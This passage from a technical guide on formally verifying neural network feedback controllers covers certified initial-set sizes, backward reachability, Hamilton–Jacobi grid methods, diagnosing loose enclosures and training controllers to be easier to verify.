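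*ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses bisection under a related assumption, that the number of misclassified inputs increases with the radius, and states that this assumption lacks a rigorous proof. A user can keep the settings fixed during the bisection and then test a few radii above the first failure, where any success is a valid certificate.

### Reduced initial sets in the 2026 competition

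Three results in the report by Sasaki and colleagues are for smaller initial sets than the benchmarks require.

| Benchmark and tool | Required initial set | Verified initial set | Share of volume | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: CORA | ±0.1 for position and angle, ±0.05 for their velocities | ±0.04 and ±0.02 | 2.6% | 227 s |
| Quadrotor: JuliaReach | ±0.4 in six variables | ±0.004 in six variables | 10⁻¹² of the whole | 10 s |
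| Spacecraft docking: JuliaReach | velocities ±0.28 | velocities ±0.14 | 25% | 7 s |

On the cart-pole, CORA certified a set with 40% of the full radius in each of the four dimensions, which is about 2.6% of the full set's volume (0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026). Sasaki and colleagues list no runs on sets between the reduced and full sizes, so the tools may be able to certify larger radii than these.

CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the full quadrotor set, so the true limit for the quadrotor is at least 0.4. JuliaReach certifies at most one hundredth of that limit, and the entire difference is due to looseness in its analysis.

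Three boxes per variable, or 81 in total, are enough to cover the full set for the cart-pole. Verifying them one after another at 227 seconds each would take about five hours. The quadrotor would need 10¹² boxes, by the earlier count. These estimates hold only if every box is as easy to verify as the central one, and boxes further from the balanced position may fail.

In the docking benchmark, some initial states almost violate the specification, which limits the spacecraft's speed to 0.2 + 0.002054 times its distance from the other spacecraft. The closest initial position is 99 metres away, where the limit is 0.403 metres per second. Velocities of 0.28 in both directions give a speed of 0.396, only 0.007 below the limit. Halving the velocity ranges increases this margin to 0.205. Any range wider than about ±0.285 violates the specification at time zero, whatever the controller does. The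 true limit for the velocity range is therefore between ±0.14 and ±0.285.

### Why a certificate does not extend to a larger set

A certificate applies only to the states that the verifier enclosed. Consider a plant whose next state is 1.5x + u, with the controller

u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1).

Between −1 and 1, the control input equals −x, so each step halves the state and the verifier can prove this without approximation error. Beyond that range, the control input stays at −1 or 1. A state of 1.9 still returns to zero, but 2.1 goes to 2.15, then to 2.225, and grows without limit. The exact result for [−1, 1] does not show this divergence, because neither neuron changes sign within that set.

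Simulations can support a weaker statement about a set larger than the one certified. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) enlarges initial zonotopes beyond its theoretical guarantee and uses sampled runs to show that a future run meets the specification with 99.9% confidence. This result applies to a run from a randomly drawn initial state, so the enlarged set could still contain a small region from which every run fails. A formal certificate would rule out such a region.

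### Sets with unequal radii

Equal radii waste volume if the system is much more sensitive to some variables than to others. Suppose the margin of the proof is approximately

m − s₁r₁ − … − s_n r_n,

where m is the margin for the central state alone, rᵢ is the radius in variable i, and sᵢ is the sensitivity to that variable. The box with the largest volume has

rᵢ = m/(n sᵢ),

so each variable uses an equal share of the margin. With m = 1 and sensitivities of 9 and 1, the largest equal radii are 0.1 and 0.1. The best unequal ones are 0.056 and 0.5, and they give a box with 2.8 times the area. The coefficients of a linear bound can serve as estimates of the sensitivities, but they change with the set, so the verifier has to check the new box.

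Spacecraft docking is a good candidate. A box with a range of ±0.28 for one velocity and ±0.14 for the other has twice the volume of the set JuliaReach verified. It limits the initial speed to 0.313, which leaves a margin of 0.09. If a verifier certified both this box and the one with the two ranges swapped, the certificates would cover the union of the two boxes.

A shaped set need not be a box. Li and colleagues certify sets of the form V(x) < ρ, where V is a function that is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. Since alpha-beta-CROWN works on boxes, it checks that every state x in a surrounding box satisfies at least one of two conditions:

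- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is outside the shaped set
- the next state is inside the box, and its value of V is at most (1 − κ)V(x), for a fixed κ above zero.

If the check succeeds, every run that starts in the set where V ≤ ρ stays there for any number of steps and converges to the target. With V = x₁² + 4x₂², for example, the set is an ellipse twice as long in x₁ as in x₂. The user can bisect over ρ, but first needs a suitable V, which often comes from training a second network.

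Disturbances also impose a minimum size on such sets. If a disturbance can increase V by as much as ν at each step, the theorem that Li and colleagues use requires ρ ≥ ν/κ, because the disturbance could push the state out of a smaller set. With κ = 0.1 and ν = 0.02, ρ must be at least 0.2. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2026) starts from a small certified set and enlarges it by further verification, first with the original function and then with a learned one.

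### Computing safe initial sets backwards

Backward analysis starts from the goal or the unsafe region and directly computes the initial states that lead to it. For a goal, the verifier needs an inner set, in which every state is certain to reach the goal. For an unsafe region, it needs an outer set, which contains every state that might enter the region. Initial states outside the outer set are safe for the number of steps analysed.

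Networks are hard to invert, so most methods approximate the network over a domain and then solve for the state. With the halving controller on the domain [−D, D], the approximation places the next state within D/4 of x/2. For the target [−0.5, 0.5], the exact set is |x| ≤ 1, the inner set is |x| ≤ 1 − D/2, and the outer set is |x| ≤ 1 + D/2.

If D = 4, the outer set is ±3 and the inner set is empty. Repeatedly using the outer set as the new domain gives ±2.5, then ±2.25, approaching ±2. The inner set needs a smaller domain, and the best choice, D = 2/3, gives ±2/3. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) starts with the set of states from which some input within the control limits leads to the target. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* divides the domain into pieces, which helps particularly when the inner set would otherwise be empty.

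In the FABRIC paper, Akinwande and colleagues apply repeated domain refinement to nonlinear plants and compare it over five steps with HyBReach-MILP, the method from *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*. These are the times and outer-set volumes for the medium-sized controllers.

| Benchmark | HyBReach-MILP | New method, no refinement | New method, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
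| TORA | 1.1 s, 0.139 | 2.6 s, 0.157 | 5.2 s, 0.041 |
| Unicycle | 4,981 s, 1,700 | 55 s, 151 | 125 s, 42 |
| Attitude control | 1,903 s, 373,000 | 91 s, 25,700 | 1,060 s, 125 |

HyBReach-MILP often reached the time limit of 900 seconds per solver call on the two harder benchmarks, which also loosened its sets.

For inner sets, Akinwande and colleagues propose three methods. Each begins with an outer set and certifies its result with a forward analysis.

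- SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre, with a separate factor for each variable, until the forward enclosure fits inside the target.
- CRISP samples the outer box, keeps the points that reach the target, and finds a large box inside their convex hull.
- CLEAN finds a large box that contains none of the sampled points that miss the target.

The next table gives their times and volumes for the same controllers, again over five steps, with an older tool called BURNS for comparison.

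| Benchmark | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN | BURNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 6.7 s, 0.000019 | 8.8 s, 0.00038 | 6.8 s, 0.0000024 | 33 s, 0.00064 |
| Unicycle | 126 s, 0.0059 | 117 s, 0.034 | 36 s, 0.015 | 1,524 s, no set |
| Attitude control | 18,528 s, 0.00013 | 5,724 s, 0.00067 | 14,280 s, 0.00045 | failed |

CRISP gave the largest certified set on all three benchmarks. In six dimensions, its fivefold advantage in volume over SHARP corresponds to a box with sides about 31% longer. SHARP is the method closest to bisection, and its repeated forward analyses took more than five hours on attitude control. Its boxes must also share the outer box's centre. BURNS found a larger set on TORA, but without the final forward check.

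### Safe sets on a grid

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the whole set of safe states at once. It divides the state space into a grid and calculates, for each grid point, how close the worst possible errors and disturbances could bring the system to failure. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses this method to find how much measurement error a controller tolerates.

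Lin and colleagues first analysed an aircraft that must stay within 10 metres of a runway's centreline while a neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images. They measured the network's errors on test images and built the perturbation set from separate bounds on position and heading errors, chosen to contain a given share of the measured errors. Each analysis used about a million grid points and took at most two seconds. The initial state was safe with bounds that covered 99.68% of the observed errors but unsafe at 99.7%. The gap is so narrow because the control law that uses the estimates is a simple formula, for which the worst error can be calculated exactly. The guarantee does not cover the remaining 0.32% of errors.

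For a neural network controller, a verifier must also bound the network's output around every grid point. For a rover with three state variables and errors that grew over time, alpha-beta-CROWN took about 30 minutes to do this for 100 million points, and the grid analysis took another 20 seconds. For the controller that this network imitates, Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs from each grid state with random errors, but the simulations missed many of the unsafe states.

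Lin and colleagues compared the grid method with NNV on a simpler rover problem. NNV's estimate of the unsafe set was 1.9 times as large by volume for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV enclosed the set in a box after every step, and they attribute the growing difference to the wrapping effect. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, compared with 27 seconds for the grid method on a graphics processor.

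The grid limits the method to systems with few variables. At 100 points per variable, three variables require a million points, six require 10¹², and the quadrotor's twelve would require 10²⁴. The computed solution is also approximate, both at the grid points and between them, so a strict proof would need a bound on its error. For larger systems, forward verification of boxes with unequal radii is usually more practical.

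## Deciding when to stop refining and what to change instead

When a proof fails for the required initial set, the user can certify a smaller set or keep refining the settings. Neither helps much if the enclosure is too large because of something the settings do not affect. A few short tests can show where the excess arises and whether more computation could remove enough of it for the proof to succeed. If it could not, changing the controller, the verification method or the part of the system that needs a proof may be quicker.

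### Finding where the enclosure starts to grow

The user first compares the width of the enclosure with the width of the simulated states at every control step, measuring both in the direction of the specification. The step to examine is the first one where the ratio of enclosure width to simulated width clearly rises, because every later step starts from a set that is already too large. The widths in this table are invented.

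| Control step | Simulated states | Enclosure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 1.07 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 1.43 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 2.08 |

The ratio jumps at step 7, so the user tests that step on its own.

1. Save the enclosure from step 6 and simulate one control step from many points in it, including its corners. Suppose these runs span 0.45 at step 7. The analysis of step 7 alone has then added 0.15.
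2. Rerun step 7 from the saved enclosure three times, tightening one thing each time: the network (a higher order, or splitting), the plant (a shorter time step or a higher order) and order reduction (twice the generator limit).
3. Compare the widths. If they are 0.47, 0.595 and 0.59, the network causes most of the excess.
4. Tighten all three together. If the width falls well below the best single result, the settings depend on one another. If no test narrows the set, the excess has another cause.

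The saved enclosure must include its generators and shared factors. If the user saves only the bounds, the test itself loses the dependencies between variables, and its result is misleading.

Sometimes the ratio of the enclosure's width to the true reachable set's width rises by a similar factor at every step. A rise of 5% per step makes the enclosure about 11 times too wide after 50 steps, even though no single step is responsible. The verifier is probably losing precision each time it stores the set. This can be tested by bounding two or three control steps together or by changing the set representation.

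The structure of the problem can also help identify the cause of imprecision. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA's enclosure "explodes" on the spacecraft docking benchmark, although simulated runs look stable. The plant is linear, so a verifier can follow its motion almost exactly, and shorter time steps are unlikely to help much. The network is a more likely cause, because it has two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons and its position inputs each span 36 metres. The nonlinear specification, to which Sasaki and colleagues attribute the benchmark's difficulty, makes the final check harder but can't make the enclosure grow.

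### Estimating what further refinement can gain

The shortfall is how far the enclosure extends past the limit. To estimate whether refinement can remove it, the user doubles the computing time spent on the setting that the tests identified and records how far the edge of the enclosure moves.

Suppose two doublings moved the edge by 0.04 and then 0.02, and the shortfall is still 0.03. If every gain is half the previous one, the next doubling will gain 0.01, and all further doublings together will gain at most 0.02. In general, if the last gain was d and each gain is q times the one before, with q below 1, the total still to come is

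dq/(1 − q).

A simple rule is to stop when the next doubling is unlikely to close the shortfall. This can stop a run slightly too early, as with a shortfall of 0.012, where two more doublings would have been enough. The formula identifies such cases.

One more split can complete a proof even if earlier splits gained little, because a ReLU neuron's error disappears once its input has the same sign throughout a piece. Before giving up on refinement, the user can run the difficult control step once with much finer settings.

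### Four causes of a plateau

An enclosure may stop narrowing because the true reachable set already nearly fills it. The remaining margin is then a property of the system, and only a different controller, specification or initial set can increase it. Random simulation can miss extreme states and so make the enclosure look looser than it is. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) reports a test in which a million simulated flights of a small drone included only seven collisions. A user who ran 100,000 flights would have had about an even chance of seeing none, and might have wrongly concluded that the enclosure touched the obstacle only because it was too loose. A targeted search for violations, or an inner enclosure, gives better evidence of whether the enclosure is too loose.

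Disturbances can also put a floor under the width. Consider a system whose next state is ax + w, where a lies between −1 and 1 and the disturbance w is at most W in size. Over many steps, the true reachable set approaches

±W/(1 − |a|),

which is ±0.2 for a = 0.5 and W = 0.1, even if the initial state is known exactly. Splitting the initial set cannot reduce this. Random disturbances rarely reveal the floor, because reaching it takes the worst value at almost every step. The simulation should therefore choose each disturbance to push the state towards the limit. For a = 0.5 that means a constant disturbance, and for a = −0.5 one that alternates in sign. Setting W to zero in the verifier shows how much of the width the disturbance causes.

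The remedy is to reduce the disturbance or its effect. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a rover's position error grows while it drives in the dark. Switching on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses energy. They computed how long the rover could safely drive without lights from each state, and derived a rule that switches the lights on only when necessary.

A third cause is that the user is refining the wrong setting. Shortening the time step does little if the network causes most of the error, and can even widen the set if most of the error comes from order reduction. The main source of error is not always the obvious one. For example, removing the box that NNV stored after every step reduced its unsafe set only from 2.38 to 2.04 times the size of the grid method's for a one-second horizon, although Lin and colleagues attributed NNV's growing looseness to these boxes. About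 three quarters of the excess remained, so most of it came from something else, such as the bounds on the network or the plant. Without the boxes, the number of sets also grew exponentially, which made horizons much beyond one second impractical.

Finally, the set representation may be unable to fit the true shape of the reachable set. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo et al., 2024) shows this with a car whose turning rate is uncertain. The car's possible final positions form a curved band. Even with the settings that gave the tightest result, CORA's zonotope method produced a large convex set that covered the empty space inside the curve. Polynomial zonotopes followed the band closely and took 0.25 seconds, compared with 0.18 for CORA's method. Plotting simulated states over the enclosure usually reveals this problem.

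### A plateau measured on a linear system

Huang and colleagues also measured how slowly splitting can improve a bound. Their systems are linear with uncertain coefficients and contain no neural network. They took one polynomial zonotope they had already computed for a system with five variables and calculated how far it extends in six directions. CORA does this by splitting the polynomial zonotope into pieces, enclosing each piece in an ordinary zonotope and bounding those zonotopes, while their own method optimises over the polynomial zonotope directly.

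| Direction | 10 splits | 20 splits | 30 splits | Direct optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41%, 0 s | 0.36%, 9 s | 0.34%, 227 s | 0, 16 s |
| 2 | 0.60%, 1 s | 0.54%, 54 s | 0.52%, 5,818 s | 0, 16 s |
| 3 | 0.49%, 1 s | 0.49%, 344 s | 0.49%, 3,087 s | 0, 15 s |
| 4 | 0.98%, 0 s | 0.88%, 43 s | 0.83%, 1,156 s | 0, 16 s |
| 5 | 0.74%, 1 s | 0.72%, 358 s | time limit | 0, 15 s |
| 6 | 0.79%, 0 s | 0.64%, 330 s | 0.59%, 521 s | 0, 15 s |

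In direction 2, going from 10 to 20 splits removed 0.06 percentage points of error, and going from 20 to 30 removed 0.02. If every further ten splits remove a third as much as the previous ten, the error will settle near 0.51%. Going from 20 to 30 splits also multiplied the computing time by 108. If the next ten splits did the same, they would take about a week and reduce the error by less than 0.01 points.

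The percentages need careful reading. If f is the bound from splitting and f* the value from direct optimisation, the error is

|f − f*|/|f*|.

Direct optimisation therefore has zero error by definition, which is reasonable because it finds the exact extent of the polynomial zonotope. But the error does not measure how far the polynomial zonotope extends beyond the true reachable set, and that excess could be much more than 0.5%. The percentage also depends on the set's distance from the origin. For a set that extends from 9.9 to 10.1, an error of 0.5% is about 0.05, or a quarter of the set's width.

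Direct optimisation is fast here because no factor has an exponent above 1. The extent therefore changes linearly with each factor when the others are fixed, so the maximum occurs when every factor is −1 or 1. The 96 dependent factors in this set still give 2⁹⁶ combinations. The method reduces this number by treating groups of factors separately when no term contains factors from more than one group. For example, seven factors in groups of four, two and one need 16 + 4 + 2 = 22 combinations instead of 128. If a single factor links two groups, the method separates them by fixing that factor at −1 and then at 1.

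Splitting does not use this structure. If each split halves the range of one factor, then after 30 splits at least 66 of the 96 factors still have their full range in every piece, which probably explains the plateau. A user whose tool reports too loose a bound should therefore check whether the set itself is loose or only the method used to bound it. However, this optimiser often won't apply to neural network controllers, because quadratic approximations of neurons produce squared terms.

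### Training a controller on sets

If the network causes most of the excess, a different network may be easier to verify. The navigation benchmark in the 2026 competition tests this with two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. They steer a robot that must avoid an obstacle for six seconds and finish in a goal region. One controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses individual states, and the other was trained on sets of states.

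| Tool | Ordinary controller | Controller trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, recursive splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax, continuous feedback | no result listed | 33 s, 225 pieces |

CORA was about 180 times as fast on the controller trained on sets as on the other controller, and CROWN-Reach was six times as fast, so the benefit extends to more than one tool. The benchmark has only one controller of each kind, so part of the difference between the controllers could come from chance in training.

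Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe this kind of training. Their method trains two networks: the controller and a critic, which estimates the future reward of an action. For every state it visits, the method forms a box of half-width ε around the state and encloses the controller's possible outputs in a zonotope. It then passes the states and outputs through the critic. The critic's loss, which training tries to minimise, is

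½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln D,

where c is the centre of the critic's output set, y the target value, D the width of the set, and η a weight. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards small sets. Because of the logarithm, halving D reduces the loss by the same amount whether D is 1 or 0.01. The controller's update works similarly, increasing the expected reward while shrinking the sets.

D is the width of the computed set, including its approximation error, so training can reduce D by making the controller less sensitive to its input or by making the network easier to enclose. Three of the paper's four authors also develop CORA, which uses similar enclosures, so the training may benefit CORA more than other tools.

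Wendl and colleagues report that their controllers can be verified under perturbations up to nine times as large as controllers trained in the standard way can, and that certified worst-case performance improves. Neither result measures how much performance the controllers lose when there are no perturbations. A loss could arise, for example, if the next state is x + u and the controller is u = −kx. An input range of ±ε then produces outputs of ±kε, so a penalty on the output's width always pushes training toward a smaller k. With k = 0.5, the state falls from 1 to below 0.01 in seven steps, but with k = 0.25 it takes 17.

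In the navigation benchmark, the controller trained on sets still meets the specification, but the specification does not cover energy use or how directly the robot drives. To measure any loss in performance, the user can simulate both controllers from the same states without perturbations and compare their reward, time to the goal and control effort. Repeating the training with several values of η shows how much performance is lost for each gain in verifiability.

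*Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses exact output sets to avoid approximation error during training, and it can handle non-convex unsafe regions. But the results depend on training settings that the user must choose largely by intuition, and computing matrix inverses takes much of the time.

### Running the verifier during training

Training on sets makes a proof more likely, but verification still happens only after training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Verification in the Loop*, instead verify the whole control loop at every update. Their algorithm shifts the controller's parameters slightly in opposite directions and computes the reachable set for each version. It measures how far both sets are from the unsafe region and the goal, then adjusts the parameters to move the reachable set away from the unsafe region and towards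 the goal.

One experiment used two precision settings of the verifier ReachNN on the Van der Pol oscillator. The controller had only two hidden neurons, and each analysis covered 15 control steps.

| ReachNN settings | Updates | Time per update | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, Bernstein degree 1 | about 55 | 86 s | 79 min |
| Tighter, Bernstein degree 2 | about 40 | 115 s | 77 min |

The tighter setting took 34% longer per update but needed 27% fewer updates, so the total times were almost equal. The two-minute difference means little, since the number of updates in the main oscillator experiment had a standard deviation of 13. The tighter setting also used a smaller cutoff for discarding terms and a longer queue, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the degree.

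Settings that are too loose can stop learning. When Wang and colleagues tried to train a neural cruise controller over 75 steps, the enclosure became so large that changing the controller's parameters could leave it unchanged. They had to use the network for only the first six steps, to avoid the unsafe region, and a linear controller after that. During training, the enclosure needs to be tight enough to change when the controller does, but finer settings can be left for the final proof.

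The paper also compares its controllers with ones from ordinary reinforcement learning, for which the verdict was "unknown". In simulation, these controllers failed to reach the goal in 0.2% of the cruise-control runs and 21% of the oscillator runs, so the property was false for them. Wang and colleagues attribute the "unknown" verdicts to overestimation, but more precision could not have proved a false property.

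When a network has thousands of parameters, shifting them and rerunning the verifier becomes a crude way to find the best direction to change them. Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, computes derivatives of the reachable set directly. Shen and Chou use these derivatives to train controllers and plant models, and to improve a robot's planned motions while it operates.

### Replacing set propagation with a grid

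For a system with three or four variables, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is an alternative when repeated enclosure causes the plateau. Let V(x, t) be the smallest distance to failure that the system can reach from state x between time t and the end of the run, with negative values inside the failure region. Working backwards in time, the method computes at each grid point

H = min ∇V · f(x, u, w),

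where ∇V is the gradient of V and the minimum covers every disturbance w and every control input u that the network might produce there. H is the fastest rate at which the worst case can reduce V.

The grid method does not pass a set of states from one step to the next, so the wrapping effect does not arise. Lin and colleagues still need alpha-beta-CROWN to bound u at every grid point, though, and loose bounds there enlarge the computed unsafe set. The method is therefore most useful when the tests indicate that the main source of error is the plant or the set representation, because a grid does not remove error from bounding the network.

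The grid method's advantage over NNV had almost stopped growing by the end of the comparison. The ratio between the two unsafe sets was 3.15 for a horizon of 2 seconds and 3.17 for 2.5 seconds. The experiment used one small rover problem, so other systems may behave differently.

The speed of a grid computation also makes it practical to change the controller instead of the verifier. On the aircraft taxiing problem, Lin and colleagues varied two gains, which set how strongly the aircraft corrects its position and heading. Some of the alternatives were safe under the 99.7% error bounds, where the original gains failed. At two seconds per analysis, testing 400 pairs would take less than 15 minutes. The results also showed why some gains failed. For example, a position gain that was too large made the aircraft overcorrect when its position estimate was wrong.

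### Verifying a small controller beneath a large planner

Some networks are too large for any of these settings to help. Planners that generate a robot's path from images or text, for example, can have millions of parameters. Nath and colleagues leave such a planner unverified and add a small tracking controller that steers the robot along the planned path. For a fixed path, the verifier has to analyse only the tracking controller and the robot.

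The tracking controller can be small because it only corrects deviations from the path. In most of the experiments, it has two hidden layers of eight neurons each. Nath and colleagues found that larger networks tracked more accurately and had smaller true reachable sets, but their computed sets were larger. For a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the computed set grew without bound although the simulated trajectories stayed together. If such growth prevents a proof, a smaller network can give tighter provable bounds even if it tracks less accurately.

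The next table gives the time to bound 100 steps jointly for one path. In two rows, a trained network replaces the equations of motion.

| Robot | Pieces of the initial set | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, equations | not listed | 101 s |
| Unicycle, trained model | not listed | 52 s |
| Planar quadcopter, 6 variables, equations | 4 | 123 s |
| Planar quadcopter, trained model | 25 | 60 s |
| Quadcopter, 12 variables, equations | 4 | 2,153 s |

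These times are too long for verifying each new path while the robot moves, so Nath and colleagues verify a library of paths in advance. When the planner proposes a new path, the robot follows the closest one in the library. If obstacles move, the robot only has to compare the stored reachable sets with the obstacles' new positions, which took 0.12 seconds in one test.

A larger library imitates the planner more closely. Let p be the probability that a randomly generated path is close enough to the one the planner will propose. For a robot without disturbances, and if all such nearby paths pass verification, the library contains one of them with probability at least 1 − α after

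ln(1/α)/p

random paths. With p = α = 0.05, this is 60 paths. Verifying them one after another would take about two hours for the planar quadcopter and 36 hours for the one with 12 variables.

On the planar quadcopter, 78.5% of 126 paths from one planner were safe when the robot executed them directly, and 94.4% were safe with the tracking controller. The certified paths are 100% safe, but this figure is not directly comparable because the method discards every path that fails verification.

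The certificate covers the stored paths, the chosen initial states and disturbances within the assumed bounds. It applies to a model that moves in steps of 0.05 or 0.1 seconds, so collisions between steps need a separate check. It does not cover new paths from the planner. If the robot starts outside the certified initial states, or no stored path suits the task, it needs a new proof or a safe fallback, such as stopping.
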